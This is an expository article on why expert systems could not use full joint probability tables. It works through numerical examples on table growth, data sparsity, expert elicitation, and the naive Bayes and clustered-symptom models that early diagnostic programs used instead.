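# Why full joint probability tables were infeasible for expert systems, and the models used instead

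## What a joint probability table is and why expert systems wanted one

*Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) defines an expert system roughly as a computer program that reasons about one specialised field at the level of a human expert or better. The usual examples are two programs from the 1970s, MYCIN, which helped physicians diagnose bacterial infections, and PROSPECTOR, which helped geologists look for ore. PROSPECTOR represented each kind of deposit as a network of inference rules leading from field observations to a conclusion about what lay underground (Hart, Duda and Einaudi, *PROSPECTOR*, 1978).

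Conclusions of this kind are uncertain because findings seldom prove them. For example, in one set of heart-disease figures from the early 1960s, severe cyanosis (a blue tinge of the skin) with clubbed fingers occurs in 65% of patients with tricuspid atresia and 90% of patients with pulmonary atresia, two different heart malformations. Seeing it gives a physician some evidence, but not enough to name the disease.

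A joint probability table, also called the full joint distribution, lists the probability of every possible combination of findings and conclusions. An expert system could use it to compute any probability involving those findings and conclusions. But the table doubles in size with each yes/no finding added, so most methods that expert-system builders used in the 1970s and 1980s avoided it.

### A table with eight cells

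Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (1985), in *An Odds Ratio Based Inference Engine*, use an example small enough to check by hand. It has two findings, e1 and e2, and one conclusion, c, each either true or false. They don't assign meanings to the letters, but c could stand for a disease and e1 and e2 for the results of two tests. Three true/false variables have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so the table has eight entries, or cells.

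| | c false | c true | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e1 false, e2 false | .05 | .20 | .25 |
| e1 false, e2 true | .10 | .10 | .20 |
| e1 true, e2 false | .10 | .25 | .35 |
| e1 true, e2 true | .15 | .05 | .20 |
| Sum | .40 | .60 | 1.00 |

The .25 in the "c true" column, for instance, is the probability that a case has e1, lacks e2 and has c. The eight cells cover every possibility exactly once, so they add up to 1, and any seven of them determine the eighth.

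A contingency table has the same layout, filled with counts of observed cases. A clinic that had seen 1,000 patients and found 250 of them in that same cell would divide by the total and get .25. (Vaughan and colleagues use "contingency table" for both.)

A marginal is the probability of some of the variables without regard to the others, and one gets it by summing. The marginal probability of c is

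P(c) = .20 + .10 + .25 + .05 = .60.

Similarly, P(e1) = .55 and P(e2) = .40. The right-hand column of the table gives the marginal probabilities of the pair e1 and e2.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. To find it, one keeps only the cells that agree with what one has observed and asks what share of their total belongs to c:

- P(c | e1) = (.25 + .05) / (.10 + .15 + .25 + .05) = .30 / .55 = .545
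- P(c | e2) = (.10 + .05) / (.10 + .15 + .10 + .05) = .15 / .40 = .375
- P(c | e1 and e2) = .05 / (.15 + .05) = .05 / .20 = .25

So both findings count against c, e2 more heavily than e1, and together they lower its probability from .60 to .25. For a patient with both findings, .25 is the exact probability of c. Any shortcut that uses less than the full table has to come close to that figure to be useful here.

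Suppose an expert supplies the probabilities of c, e1 and e2, together with P(c | e1) = .545 and P(c | e2) = .375, but nothing about how often the two findings occur together. Many different sets of eight cells fit those five numbers. Across them, P(c | e1, e2) ranges from 0, when nobody with both findings has c, to .60. The .25 was calculated from the cells themselves, and no formula for combining .545 with .375 can recover it without some further assumption.

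### Odds and Bayes' theorem

The odds of c are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Before any finding comes in, they are .60 / .40 = 1.5. Odds are convenient because Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence, becomes a single multiplication. In its ordinary form the theorem is

P(c | e1) = P(e1 | c) × P(c) / P(e1),

and in odds form

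odds of c after seeing e1 = odds of c before × P(e1 | c) / P(e1 | not c).

The fraction at the end, the likelihood ratio, compares how often the finding occurs when c is true with how often it occurs when c is false. From the table, P(e1 | c) = .30 / .60 = .50 and P(e1 | not c) = .25 / .40 = .625, so the ratio is .8. The odds drop from 1.5 to 1.2, which gives a probability of 1.2 / 2.2 = .545. For both findings at once, the ratio is (.05 / .60) / (.15 / .40) = .222, so the odds drop from 1.5 to .333 and the probability is .25. Both probabilities match the earlier results because the theorem only rearranges the same sums.

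The rearrangement matters in practice because it separates the frequency of a symptom within a disease from the frequency of the disease itself. Warner, Toronto and colleagues (1961), in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*, expected the first to stay the same from one laboratory to the next, whereas the second depends on which patients come in. Results from their own laboratory in Salt Lake City supported the point about disease frequency. They had put the share of referred patients with normal hearts at 10%, but when Toronto, Veasy and Warner (1963) followed up a later series in *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease*, normal hearts made up nearly 32% of the observations.

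### Independence, with and without the conclusion

Two findings are independent if learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities. Here the product is .55 × .40 = .22, but the probability in the table is .20, so e1 and e2 are not quite independent.

Two findings are conditionally independent given c if, once we know whether c is true, learning one does not change the probability of the other. In the running table, e1 and e2 are not conditionally independent either. Among cases with c, the probability of e2 is .15 / .60 = .25, but among those that also have e1 it is .05 / .30 = .167. Among cases without c, the corresponding probabilities are .625 and .60, a much smaller difference.

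Two symptoms can be associated in the population at large and still be conditionally independent given the disease. If one disease produces both, they tend to appear in the same patients, but among patients with that disease, one symptom may be no more common in those who have the other. Warner and colleagues made this point in 1961. An association that arose only because diseases differ in their symptoms did no harm to their method, but a direct causal link between two symptoms did. They therefore did not list clubbing of the fingers as a separate symptom, because in their patients it occurred with severe cyanosis, and counting both would have counted the same evidence twice.

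### What made the table attractive

One attraction of a joint table is that it supports reasoning in any direction, whereas an if-then rule runs from evidence to conclusion and is hard to run backwards. The same eight numbers give the probability of c given e1 for diagnosis, the probability of e2 given c (.25) for prediction, and the probability of e2 given e1 (.20 / .55 = .364) for the relation between findings.

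Henrion and colleagues describe another kind of reasoning that rules handle badly. Suppose a person sneezes, and either a cold or an allergy could be the cause. If a cat then appears, an allergy becomes more likely and a cold less likely, even though the cat has no direct bearing on colds. A rule-based system needs a special rule to make this inference. With a joint table over the four variables (cold, allergy, cat and sneezing), the inference follows from the ordinary sums.

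A joint table can also represent any form of dependence, which is the reason Vaughan and colleagues give for building on such tables. In their example, when e2 is absent, finding e1 lowers the probability of c from .80 to .714, which multiplies the odds by .625. When e2 is present, finding e1 lowers it from .50 to .25, which multiplies the odds by .333. So e1 is much stronger evidence against c when e2 is present. A system that gave e1 one fixed weight would be wrong in at least one of these cases, whereas a joint table can represent both without any special provision.

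Researchers disagreed about whether handling uncertainty required probability. *In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) argued that it did, and that the many rival schemes in the artificial intelligence literature were unnecessary. But the disagreement was partly about feasibility. According to Henrion and colleagues, the developers of MYCIN and PROSPECTOR intended their schemes as approximations to the probabilistic ideal, which they thought was unattainable.

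### The first Bayesian diagnosis programs

Physicians had put Bayes' theorem on a computer well before MYCIN. The program that Warner and colleagues described in 1961 covered 33 categories (32 congenital heart defects and "normal") and 50 symptoms, among which they counted age, heart murmurs and electrocardiogram readings. They stored the frequency of each disease and a matrix of 33 × 50 = 1,650 entries for the frequency of each symptom within each disease, rather than a joint table. The program multiplied the relevant entries together as if the symptoms were conditionally independent given the disease. Warner and colleagues wrote special instructions for symptoms that exclude one another, such as the three age groups.

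One of their cases shows why such a program has to account for absent findings. The patient was over 20, tired easily and became breathless when lying flat. Using only the symptoms that were present, the program gave tetralogy of Fallot, a combination of several heart defects, the highest probability. When the calculation also included the absent symptoms, the probability was .83 for isolated pulmonary stenosis (a narrowing on the way from the heart to the lungs) and .11 for tetralogy. Surgery confirmed the stenosis. Omitting only the breathlessness would have raised the probability of stenosis from .83 to .97, so one wrongly ticked box could noticeably shift a diagnosis.

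In the first 36 cases, the program's leading diagnosis was right at least as often as that of three experienced cardiologists. In a larger evaluation in 1963, three physicians made 202 observations on 74 patients, and each physician's diagnoses were compared with those the program computed from the same observations. The program gave the correct diagnosis a probability of at least 1% in 90% of cases, and the physicians did so in 88%. That is a lenient standard, but the average probability given to the correct diagnosis was also nearly equal, 62% against 61%. The program improved most on the least experienced physician, a resident, who listed the right diagnosis in 76% of cases, compared with the program's 88%. Warner, Toronto and Veasy (1964), in *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease*, reported that the program was as accurate as an experienced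 specialist and was still improving as they refined the matrix.

Gorry (1967), in *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, used a later version of Warner's matrix, with 35 categories and 57 attributes, and added a way of choosing which test to do next. In the running table, suppose a physician has found e1 and is considering a test for e2. The probability of c is .545, so guessing c is wrong with probability .455. The test will be positive with probability .364. If it is positive, the probability of c falls to .25, and the better guess is "not c", which is wrong with probability .25. If it is negative, the probability of c rises to .714, and guessing c is wrong with probability .286. The average chance of error after the test, weighted by the probability of each result, is .273. The test is worth doing if the reduction in error is worth more than the test costs. Gorry's program made this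 comparison for each relevant test and stopped when the best remaining test was no longer worth its cost.

Gorry tried this on nine heart patients whose records Warner had supplied. Given all the findings at once, the program reproduced the probabilities from Warner's program in every case. When it started with seven physical signs and chose further tests itself, it needed 5.8 on average, whereas a full work-up took 33. It clearly failed on one patient, who had transposition of the great vessels. The full set of findings gave that diagnosis a probability of 20%, but the shorter series of tests left it below 1%. *Experience with a Model of Sequential Diagnosis* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) then presented the approach in a biomedical computing journal. In the 1970s de Dombal and colleagues used the same simplified scheme to build a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. Henrion and colleagues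 report that it averaged over 90% correct diagnoses, compared with 65% to 80% for expert physicians.

All these programs used matrices far smaller than a joint table, and even those were hard to fill. The 1961 paper on the heart program mentions a review of 1,035 referred patients; the 1963 paper gives 452 cases as the basis of the matrix. Several of the defects had an estimated frequency of one in a thousand among referred patients, so 452 cases would include, on average, less than one patient with each of these defects. For those rows, Toronto and colleagues relied on the medical literature and their own reasoning about how a heart with the defect should behave.

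## How the table outgrows storage, data and expert judgement

The Salt Lake City heart program covered 33 diagnoses and 50 symptoms. With each symptom either present or absent, a joint table would have had 33 × 2⁵⁰ cells, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁶, compared with the matrix's 1,650 entries. That count assumes that every patient has exactly one of the 33 diagnoses. If the 32 defects could occur in any combination, the 33 categories would become 2³², more than four billion.

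### Counting the cells

Each new yes/no variable doubles the number of cells, because every existing combination splits into one where the variable is true and one where it is false. A table for n such variables therefore has 2ⁿ cells. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the last cell can be calculated from the others, which leaves 2ⁿ − 1 numbers to find.

Vaughan and colleagues mention the case of 19 pieces of evidence and one conclusion, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cells if each variable has two values. Variables with more values make the table larger still, so twenty three-valued variables give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion cells. Sixty yes/no findings give about 10¹⁸.

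A computer has to store these numbers, someone has to supply them, and the program has to add up many of them to answer a question. With 20 yes/no variables, supplying the million numbers is the first of these tasks to become impractical. At four bytes per number, the table takes about 4 megabytes, which would have fitted on one disk pack in the 1970s. If a physician knows 3 of the 19 findings, the program has to sum the 2¹⁷ = 131,072 cells that agree with them, which is slow on an old machine but possible. At sixty variables, storage and summing become hopeless too.

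### Too few patients for the cells

Suppose a hospital has complete records for 100,000 patients and wants to fill the table for 19 findings and one conclusion. The records would average 0.095 patients per cell. Even if every patient fell into a different cell, 948,576 cells, or 90%, would be empty. To average ten patients per cell, the hospital would need 10.5 million records.

Patients are also spread unevenly across the table, so more cells are empty than the average number of patients per cell would suggest. *Combinations of multiple long term conditions and risk of hospital admission* (Islam, Shabnam and colleagues, 2024) examined 19 conditions, such as cancer, dementia and type 2 diabetes, using linked medical records for 48 million adults in England. Nineteen conditions have 524,288 possible combinations, which gives an average of 92 people for each. Yet only a little over 52,000 combinations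 occurred, about a tenth of those possible. At least 19.7 million people were in the single cell for having none of the conditions.

Many of the combinations that did occur had too little data to use. There were 176,895 deaths in the period, an average of 3.4 for each observed combination. Islam and colleagues expected imprecise estimates for many of the groups, and they reported on ten combinations for admissions and ten for deaths.

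As conditions are added, the share of possible combinations that appear in the data falls quickly. In *Multimorbidity combinations, costs of hospital care and potentially preventable emergency admissions* (2021), Stokes, Guthrie and colleagues looked for 28 conditions in the records of 8.4 million hospital patients. They found 63,124 different combinations of two or more conditions, or about one in 4,250 of the more than 268 million possible.

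### Why an empty cell does not mean zero

Some empty cells stand for combinations that cannot happen, such as a patient in two age groups at once, and others for combinations that are merely rare. The two kinds cannot be told apart from the counts alone.

A table estimated from 100,000 patients will be badly wrong about a combination whose true probability is one in a million. There is about a 90% chance that none of the patients has the combination, in which case the estimate is zero. If at least one patient has it, the estimate is one in 100,000 or more, which is at least ten times too high.

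A diagnostic program that fills its table from patient records is unreliable when the records include few or no patients with a given set of findings. If only one recorded patient had those findings, and that patient had the disease, the table gives the next patient with the same findings a 100% probability of disease. If no recorded patient had them, the calculation is 0 / 0 and the program has no answer.

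An old remedy is to add one to every cell before dividing, so that no cell is empty. In a table of 2²⁰ cells, this adds 1,048,576 imaginary patients to the 100,000 real ones, who are then outnumbered more than ten to one. Suppose that 1,000 of the real patients, or 1%, have disease c. Half of all the cells are cells with c, so 524,288 of the imaginary patients have it too. The table then gives

P(c) = (1,000 + 524,288) / 1,148,576 = .46.

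A smaller constant distorts the table less, but adding .01 to each cell still gives c a probability of about 5.7%, more than five times too high. No constant helps with a set of findings that never occurred. The cells with and without c then contain only the added constant, so the probability of c is .50, regardless of what the findings are or how rare the disease is.

More refined smoothing methods do better because they estimate the probability of a rare combination from the frequencies of smaller combinations within it. This requires an assumption about how the smaller combinations determine the whole, so the result is a restricted model rather than a table that could represent any form of dependence.

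### How many records would be enough

*A short note on learning discrete distributions* (Canonne, 2020) collects short proofs, for several measures of error, of an exact result on how much data an unrestricted table needs. One measure is total variation distance, the largest amount by which the estimated table misstates the probability of any set of cells. With an error of .10, the estimated probability of any event defined from the variables is off by at most ten percentage points.

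To bring this error down to ε in a table of k cells, one needs on the order of k/ε² independent samples. (There is a further term, log(1/δ)/ε², where δ is the chance of failure one is willing to accept. For large tables it hardly matters.)

A simple proof shows that this many samples are enough. With n records, the observed share of a cell whose true probability is p typically differs from p by at most √(p/n). The total variation distance is half the sum of these differences over all the cells. The sum is largest when all k cells are equally probable, so the expected distance is at most ½√(k/n). Setting n = k/ε² makes this bound ε/2, which leaves a margin for samples with a larger error than average. With 100,000 records and 2²⁰ cells, the bound is 1.6, which guarantees nothing because the distance can never exceed 1.

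Canonne also states a matching lower bound, which means that no method can estimate the table with fewer samples in the worst case, apart from a constant factor. The last column below is calculated with that factor set to 1.

| Yes/no variables | Cells | Average per cell from 100,000 records | Records needed for an error of .10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 12,500 | 800 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 98 | about 100,000 |
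| 20 | 1,048,576 | .095 | about 105 million |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | .00009 | about 107 billion |

By this standard, 100,000 records are enough for about ten variables, and each additional variable doubles the number of records needed. Thirty variables would require more than ten times as many patients as there are people alive.

The standard is also lenient for medicine. If a disease affects one patient in a thousand, a table could leave out every case of it and add only .001 to the total error. Canonne discusses a stricter measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if the estimate gives zero probability to anything that can happen. By that measure, raw frequencies can fail with any finite number of samples. Smoothing, which adds a constant to each cell, removes the zeros and yields estimators with guarantees, but it doesn't make up for the missing data.

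However, k/ε² is a worst-case figure, and real patients cluster, which makes the common cells easier to learn. Valiant and Valiant show in *Instance Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions* that it is often possible to do considerably better than the raw frequencies without any prior assumptions. This is of limited help to a diagnostic program, because if all we know about two combinations is that neither has occurred, the data give no reason to think one more probable than the other.

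### Asking only about the conclusion

A diagnostic program mostly needs the probability of the conclusion given the findings. Storing only those probabilities would cut the running table from seven numbers to four (.80, .50, .714 and .25), but with 19 findings there would still be 2¹⁹ = 524,288 of them. Each has to be estimated from its own group of patients, and the 100,000 records supply an average of .19 patients per group.

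The smaller list also can't handle a test that nobody has done. If a physician knows only that e1 is present, the probability of c is a weighted average of .714 (without e2) and .25 (with it). The weights depend on how often e2 accompanies e1, which the four numbers don't include. A program that stored only conditional probabilities would need a separate entry for each pattern of present, absent and untested findings. For 19 findings that is 3¹⁹ entries, about 1.2 billion, which would make the list larger than the joint table.

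### The case against the table in the 1970s and 1980s

Shortliffe and Buchanan (1975), who devised MYCIN's method for handling uncertainty, set out the objection in *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine*. Part of it was the sheer amount of data. The rest concerned the way findings are related within each disease. For two findings, Bayes' theorem needs

P(e1 and e2 | c) = P(e1 | c) × P(e2 | c and e1).

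In the running table, the last factor is .167 rather than .25, so one cannot look up e2 on its own. A third finding requires a probability given c and both earlier findings, and so on. The nineteenth requires a probability for each of the 2¹⁸ = 262,144 patterns of earlier findings, in patients with the disease and again in patients without it. The total is 2²⁰ − 1 numbers, exactly as many as in the joint table. Shortliffe and Buchanan thought obtaining them would be unworkable for a program with many diagnoses, even if experts' estimates replaced data.

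They quoted the psychologist Ward Edwards, who had written about hospital records in 1972. People who knew those records had told him that it was next to impossible to find out how often even one symptom went with one diagnosis, and that for groups of symptoms the question was not worth asking. Physicians had added that diseases change, as influenza does from year to year, so old records are of little use. Edwards admitted to overstating the case a bit, and thought that anyone with trustworthy statistics should use them.

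The complaint about change is the more lasting of the two. Electronic records have done much to answer the first, as the English study of 48 million adults shows. But filling a sparse table by collecting more cases takes time. A hospital with 10,000 new patients a year would need about a thousand years to average ten per cell in a table of 2²⁰ cells. The mix of patients can shift much sooner, as the share of normal hearts did in Salt Lake City, and such a shift changes every cell in a joint table.

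Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, also named the lack of adequate data as the main practical limit on Bayes' theorem. In 1983 Charniak, in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, called the number of parameters "astronomical" and remarked that a particular combination of fifty or sixty findings is probably "unique in the history of the universe". This is plausible for patients with many abnormal findings, since sixty findings have about 10¹⁸ combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. It is less true of healthy people, millions of whom share the same cell of the table. Charniak was defending Bayesian diagnosis, and thought that suitable independence assumptions answered the objection.

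### Why experts cannot fill the gap

If the records are too thin, one could ask specialists for the numbers. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013) describes a Dutch project that did this with two cancer specialists, who were helping to build a model for choosing treatments for cancer of the oesophagus. Their part of the model was a Bayesian network, which needs only small conditional tables. It had 40 variables and needed about 1,000 probabilities, whereas a joint table for 40 yes/no variables would have more than a trillion cells.

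Patient records were too few to supply the 1,000 numbers, and a thorough search of the literature gave hardly anything usable. The standard ways of questioning experts did little better. When the specialists marked several probabilities on one line, they tended to space the marks to look nice. They found it hard or impossible to imagine a hundred patients with particular characteristics, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. Questions framed as lotteries took too long and often involved situations that were rare or unethical.

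Van der Gaag and colleagues then wrote out each question in words, next to a scale marked with both numbers and expressions such as "improbable". The specialists then gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. At 200 an hour, a table of 2²⁰ cells would take about 5,200 hours, or more than two and a half working years, not counting preparation, which took ten hours for each two-hour interview. The 1,000 probabilities took about two months to collect. At that pace, the full table would take around 175 years.

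Estimating the probabilities is perhaps a greater difficulty than finding the time. The specialists were answering questions about one feature given a few others, such as how deep a tumour of a certain shape and length is likely to have grown. To fill in a cell of the joint table, they would have to estimate the fraction of all patients with one exact pattern across 20 variables. The average answer is about one in a million, and clinical experience doesn't teach anyone to distinguish one in a million from one in ten million. Such differences add up across the table. If an expert put every cell at one in 100,000, meaning only "very rare", the total would be 10.5 instead of 1.

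Charniak thought that physicians have some idea of how often a disease produces a symptom, since they learn this in medical school, but that they know how common diseases and symptoms are only to within a few orders of magnitude at best. An expert's estimates can also contradict one another. Suppose an expert puts P(c) at .60, P(e1) at .55, P(c | e1) at .20 and P(c | not e1) at .80. The last three imply that P(c) is .47, so no joint table fits all four. Goldman and Rivest remark in *Making Maximum Entropy Computations Easier By Adding Extra Constraints* that asking experts is a well-known way to get an inconsistent set of constraints.

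Language models can answer such questions much faster than a physician. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025), Nafar, Venable and colleagues asked several models, including GPT-4o, for the probabilities in eighty published Bayesian networks. The answers were closer to the published values than random or uniform guesses were, and were especially helpful when combined with a small amount of data. To combine the two, Nafar and colleagues added imaginary cases, as in the add-one method, but divided them according to the language model's estimate. With ten imaginary cases, an estimate of .75 and one positive case among four real ones, the result is (7.5 + 1) / 14 = .61.

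This works because the imaginary cases are few and contain some information. Each question concerned one row of a small table in a network whose structure was already given. Even so, when Nafar and colleagues asked about each value of a variable separately, they had to rescale the answers because they did not necessarily add up to 1. A joint table of 20 variables would need a million estimates, mostly for combinations that no published study has counted.

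### Where the limit lies now

Statisticians can now work with contingency tables far too large to write out, as long as they don't estimate every cell freely. *Loglinear modelling of huge contingency tables* (Vinciotti and Wit, 2026) analyses 69 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. With three to five possible answers to each question, the table has 6.6 × 10³⁸ cells. Two popular R programs for fitting such tables can handle at most 2³¹ cells, about 2.1 billion, so even twenty three-valued variables are too many for them.

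The survey had 15,014 respondents, and they occupied 15,014 different cells. No two gave the same set of answers, which is what Charniak expected of patients with fifty or sixty findings. (Each question went to only about two-thirds of the respondents, and Vinciotti and Wit filled in most of the missing answers statistically, so some of the variety is artificial.)

Their method keeps all the occupied cells and takes a random sample of the empty ones, in this case five for each respondent, or 75,070 in all. It then estimates what distinguishes the occupied cells from the empty ones. The amount of computation depends on the number of respondents and the number of terms in the model rather than the number of cells. In a simulation with 13 three-valued variables, small enough to check against the complete table, the estimates were approximately unbiased but noisier than those from the complete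 table. With 40 empty cells sampled for each record, the typical squared error was .04, compared with .02 for the complete table.

Vinciotti and Wit fitted a log-linear model, which builds up the logarithm of each cell's probability from separate terms for single variables and small groups of variables. A model with a term for every pair among 69 four-valued variables would have 21,322 parameters. Theirs had far fewer, with 52 two-way and 12 three-way interactions plus the terms for single questions. One interaction linked party affiliation to views on the death penalty. They also added a penalty that pulls the estimates towards zero, because data this sparse often cannot determine them otherwise. The model gives a probability for each of the 6.6 × 10³⁸ cells, but almost all of those probabilities depend on the assumption that the omitted interactions are zero.

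## Conditional independence: what it assumes and what it saves

The first diagnosis programs used a cruder restriction than Vinciotti and Wit's model. They assumed that symptoms were independent of each other among patients with the same disease, which reduces a million cells to a few dozen numbers. The reliability of a program's answers depends on which independence assumption it makes, and writers of the period sometimes confused three different ones.

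### Three different assumptions

For two findings e1 and e2 and a conclusion c, the three assumptions are:

- Independence in the whole population: P(e1 and e2) = P(e1) × P(e2).
- Independence given the conclusion: P(e1 and e2 | c) = P(e1 | c) × P(e2 | c).
- Independence given both the conclusion and its negation: the equation for c holds, and so does the same equation with "not c" in place of c.

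Two things can be independent in the population but dependent given a third. Adding numbers to the sneezing example from Henrion and colleagues shows this. Suppose colds and allergy attacks each affect 10% of people, independently, and that people sneeze if and only if they have at least one of the two. Then 19% of people sneeze, and .10 / .19 = 53% of those who sneeze have a cold. Among sneezers who have an allergy attack, only 10% have a cold.

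Johnson's *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (1985) describes two instruments that measure the same quantity with unrelated errors. Suppose a patient's temperature is equally likely to be high, middling or low, and each of two thermometers shows a fever with probability .9 if it is high, .5 if it is middling and .1 if it is low. The two readings are independent given any one of these temperatures. But if we know only that the temperature is not high, each thermometer shows a fever with probability (.5 + .1) / 2 = .30, and both do so with probability (.25 + .01) / 2 = .13, whereas independence would give .30 × .30 = .09. If the first thermometer shows a fever, the temperature is probably middling rather than low, so the second is more likely to show one too.

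The readings are also dependent in the whole population, as symptoms of the same disease usually are. Charniak considered independence in the population "completely unreasonable" for symptoms, and gave vomiting and diarrhoea as an example.

### Deriving naive Bayes

For two findings, Bayes' theorem in odds form is

odds of c after = odds of c before × P(e1 and e2 | c) / P(e1 and e2 | not c).

If the findings are independent given c, the top of the fraction splits into P(e1 | c) × P(e2 | c). If they are also independent given "not c", the bottom splits in the same way, and we get

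odds of c after = odds of c before × [P(e1 | c) / P(e1 | not c)] × [P(e2 | c) / P(e2 | not c)].

Each further finding adds a likelihood ratio to the product. If finding e1 is absent, its ratio is P(not e1 | c) / P(not e1 | not c). If nobody has tested for e1, the program leaves out its ratio, so the program no longer needs a separate entry for each pattern of tested and untested findings.

This is naive Bayes. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) calls it simple Bayes and traces its use in medicine to a 1959 proposal by Ledley and Lusted. Critics called it "Idiot's Bayes".

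In the running table, the prior odds of c are 1.5, and the likelihood ratio is .8 for e1 and .25 / .625 = .4 for e2. For a case with both findings, naive Bayes gives odds of 1.5 × .8 × .4 = .48, or a probability of .324. The exact answer is .25. Here are all four patterns:

| Findings | Exact P(c) | Naive Bayes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | .80 | .80 |
| e2 only | .50 | .444 |
| e1 only | .714 | .706 |
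| Both | .25 | .324 |

Three of the four answers are wrong, by varying amounts, and the answer for both findings is the worst. Among cases with c, e1 and e2 tend not to occur together, so seeing both is stronger evidence against c than the two separate ratios imply. The product of those ratios is .32, but the true ratio for the pair is .222.

Some authors added independence in the whole population, which turns Bayes' theorem into

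P(c | e1 and e2) = P(c | e1) × P(c | e2) / P(c).

In the running table this gives .545 × .375 / .60 = .341. The same calculation for "not c" gives .710, so the two probabilities add up to 1.051. Charniak, who used this form, pointed out that the extra assumption affects only the denominator, which is the same for every disease, so it can't change which disease is most probable. Dividing both numbers by their total restores the naive Bayes answer, .341 / 1.051 = .324.

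But taking the unadjusted numbers as probabilities limits how strong a second finding can be. Adams gave the case of a disease with a prior probability of 1/11 and a finding that raises it to 8/11. Under the formula, a second finding can then multiply the probability by at most 11/8, because the result can't exceed 1. This rules out any second finding that on its own would raise the probability from 1/11 to more than 1/8. If the first finding proves the disease, the second can't be evidence for or against it. Adams noted that most people in the field avoided this problem by assuming independence only within each disease.

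### Thirty-nine numbers instead of a million

For 19 yes/no findings and one yes/no conclusion c, naive Bayes needs two probabilities per finding, one given c and one given "not c", plus the prior probability of c. That makes 2 × 19 + 1 = 39 numbers, compared with 1,048,575 for the joint table. A twentieth finding would add only two numbers to naive Bayes but would double the size of the joint table.

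According to Henrion and colleagues, a naive Bayes model with m yes/no findings and n diseases, of which each patient has exactly one, needs m × n conditional probabilities and n − 1 priors. With 100 diseases and 200 findings, that is 20,000 + 99 = 20,099 numbers.

Conditional independence accounts for only part of this saving. The rest comes from the formula's other assumption, that nobody has two of the diseases at once. If patients could have any combination of the 100 diseases, conditional independence would still leave 200 numbers for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2.5 × 10³² in all. Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on the field. Heckerman and colleagues accepted it for Pathfinder, their program for diagnosing lymph-node diseases, because two diseases in the same patient almost always show up in different nodes or in different parts of one node.

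In 1976 Adams wrote that even with independence the number of estimates was unmanageable for most realistic applications. At the pace of the Dutch cancer project, collecting 20,099 probabilities would take more than three years. Pathfinder shows that work on this scale was possible, though. It covered more than 60 diseases and 130 features, and its later version, which also allowed for some dependences, contained over 14,000 probabilities. Most came from expert judgement, and some were as small as one in a million.

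### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a disease has prior odds of 1 to 4, a probability of .20, and a patient has a finding with a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds rise to 1 to 1, so the probability is .50. Now suppose the program lists the same finding under two names. It multiplies by 4 twice, which gives odds of 4 to 1 and a probability of .80, although the second name adds no information about the patient. A third name would raise the probability to .94.

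Partly overlapping findings cause a smaller error of the same kind. Suppose e1 and e2 each occur in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. In half of all patients e2 copies e1, and in the rest the two are independent given the disease. Given e1, the probability of e2 is .5 + .5 × .8 = .90 with the disease and .5 + .5 × .2 = .60 without it. The second finding should therefore multiply the odds by 1.5, raising the probability of disease to .60. Naive Bayes multiplies them by 4 and again gives .80.

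Double counting can also change the diagnosis. Suppose the odds of disease start at 1 and the patient has both the duplicated finding and an unrelated one whose likelihood ratio is 1/8. The correct odds are 4 / 8 = 0.5, so the patient probably does not have the disease. Counting the duplicate raises the odds to 16 / 8 = 2, which makes the disease appear more likely than not.

In the running table, the error runs in the other direction, and naive Bayes gives too cautious an estimate for a case with both findings. *Statistical and metastatistical considerations in analysing the desirability of human Bayesian conservatism* (1981) examines whether people are right to revise their beliefs cautiously. According to its abstract, Goldstein showed in 1979 that dependence can make the odds either too high or too low. The paper argues that double-counting overlap is more typical in the real world, so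 a program that assumes independence will usually end up with inflated odds. No calculation can establish this claim about the world, but it fits medicine, where one underlying process often produces several symptoms.

*A Causal Bayesian Model for the Diagnosis of Appendicitis* describes the inflation as harmless for most systems that only list likely diseases, but serious for one that weighs disease probabilities against the benefits and harms of treatments. For example, if an operation were worthwhile above a probability of .60, the patient with the duplicated finding would have one because the program calculated .80, when the correct probability is .50. Monti and Cooper (1998), in *The impact of modeling the dependencies among patient findings on classification accuracy*, compared models on 2,287 pneumonia patients and found that modelling the dependences left accuracy unchanged but brought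 the predicted probabilities closer to the observed frequencies.

### Early work on dependent symptoms

Norusis and Jacquez (1975), in *Diagnosis. II. Diagnostic models based on attribute clusters*, proposed sorting symptoms into clusters to keep the strongest dependences without going back to the full table. Their method estimates the probability of every combination of symptoms within a cluster, then multiplies the clusters' probabilities together, as naive Bayes does with individual symptoms.

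The model needs few numbers if the clusters are small. Nineteen findings could form five clusters of three and two clusters of two. A cluster of three has eight combinations and therefore needs seven numbers, and a cluster of two needs three. The clusters then need 5 × 7 + 2 × 3 = 41 numbers given c and another 41 given "not c", which with one prior makes 83. In the running table, a cluster containing both e1 and e2 would give the exact .25, but only because it would reproduce the whole table.

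Norusis and Jacquez compared the procedure with others in Monte Carlo simulations, which use randomly generated data. They concluded that it was robust and could do better than both the independence model and the actuarial model, which relies on how often each complete pattern of symptoms has occurred. The possible gains were largest in small samples. Simulations let an investigator control how strongly the symptoms depend on one another, but they don't measure how strong the dependences are in actual patients.

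Heckerman and colleagues summarise two investigations relevant to the conditional independence assumption. In one, the accuracy of a naive Bayes program fell significantly as the number of features grew, and the investigators attributed the decline to dependences among the features. The other found that the assumption could be unrealistic even in a small domain. These results helped to turn researchers away from probability in the early 1970s, even though programs such as the one for abdominal pain had performed well.

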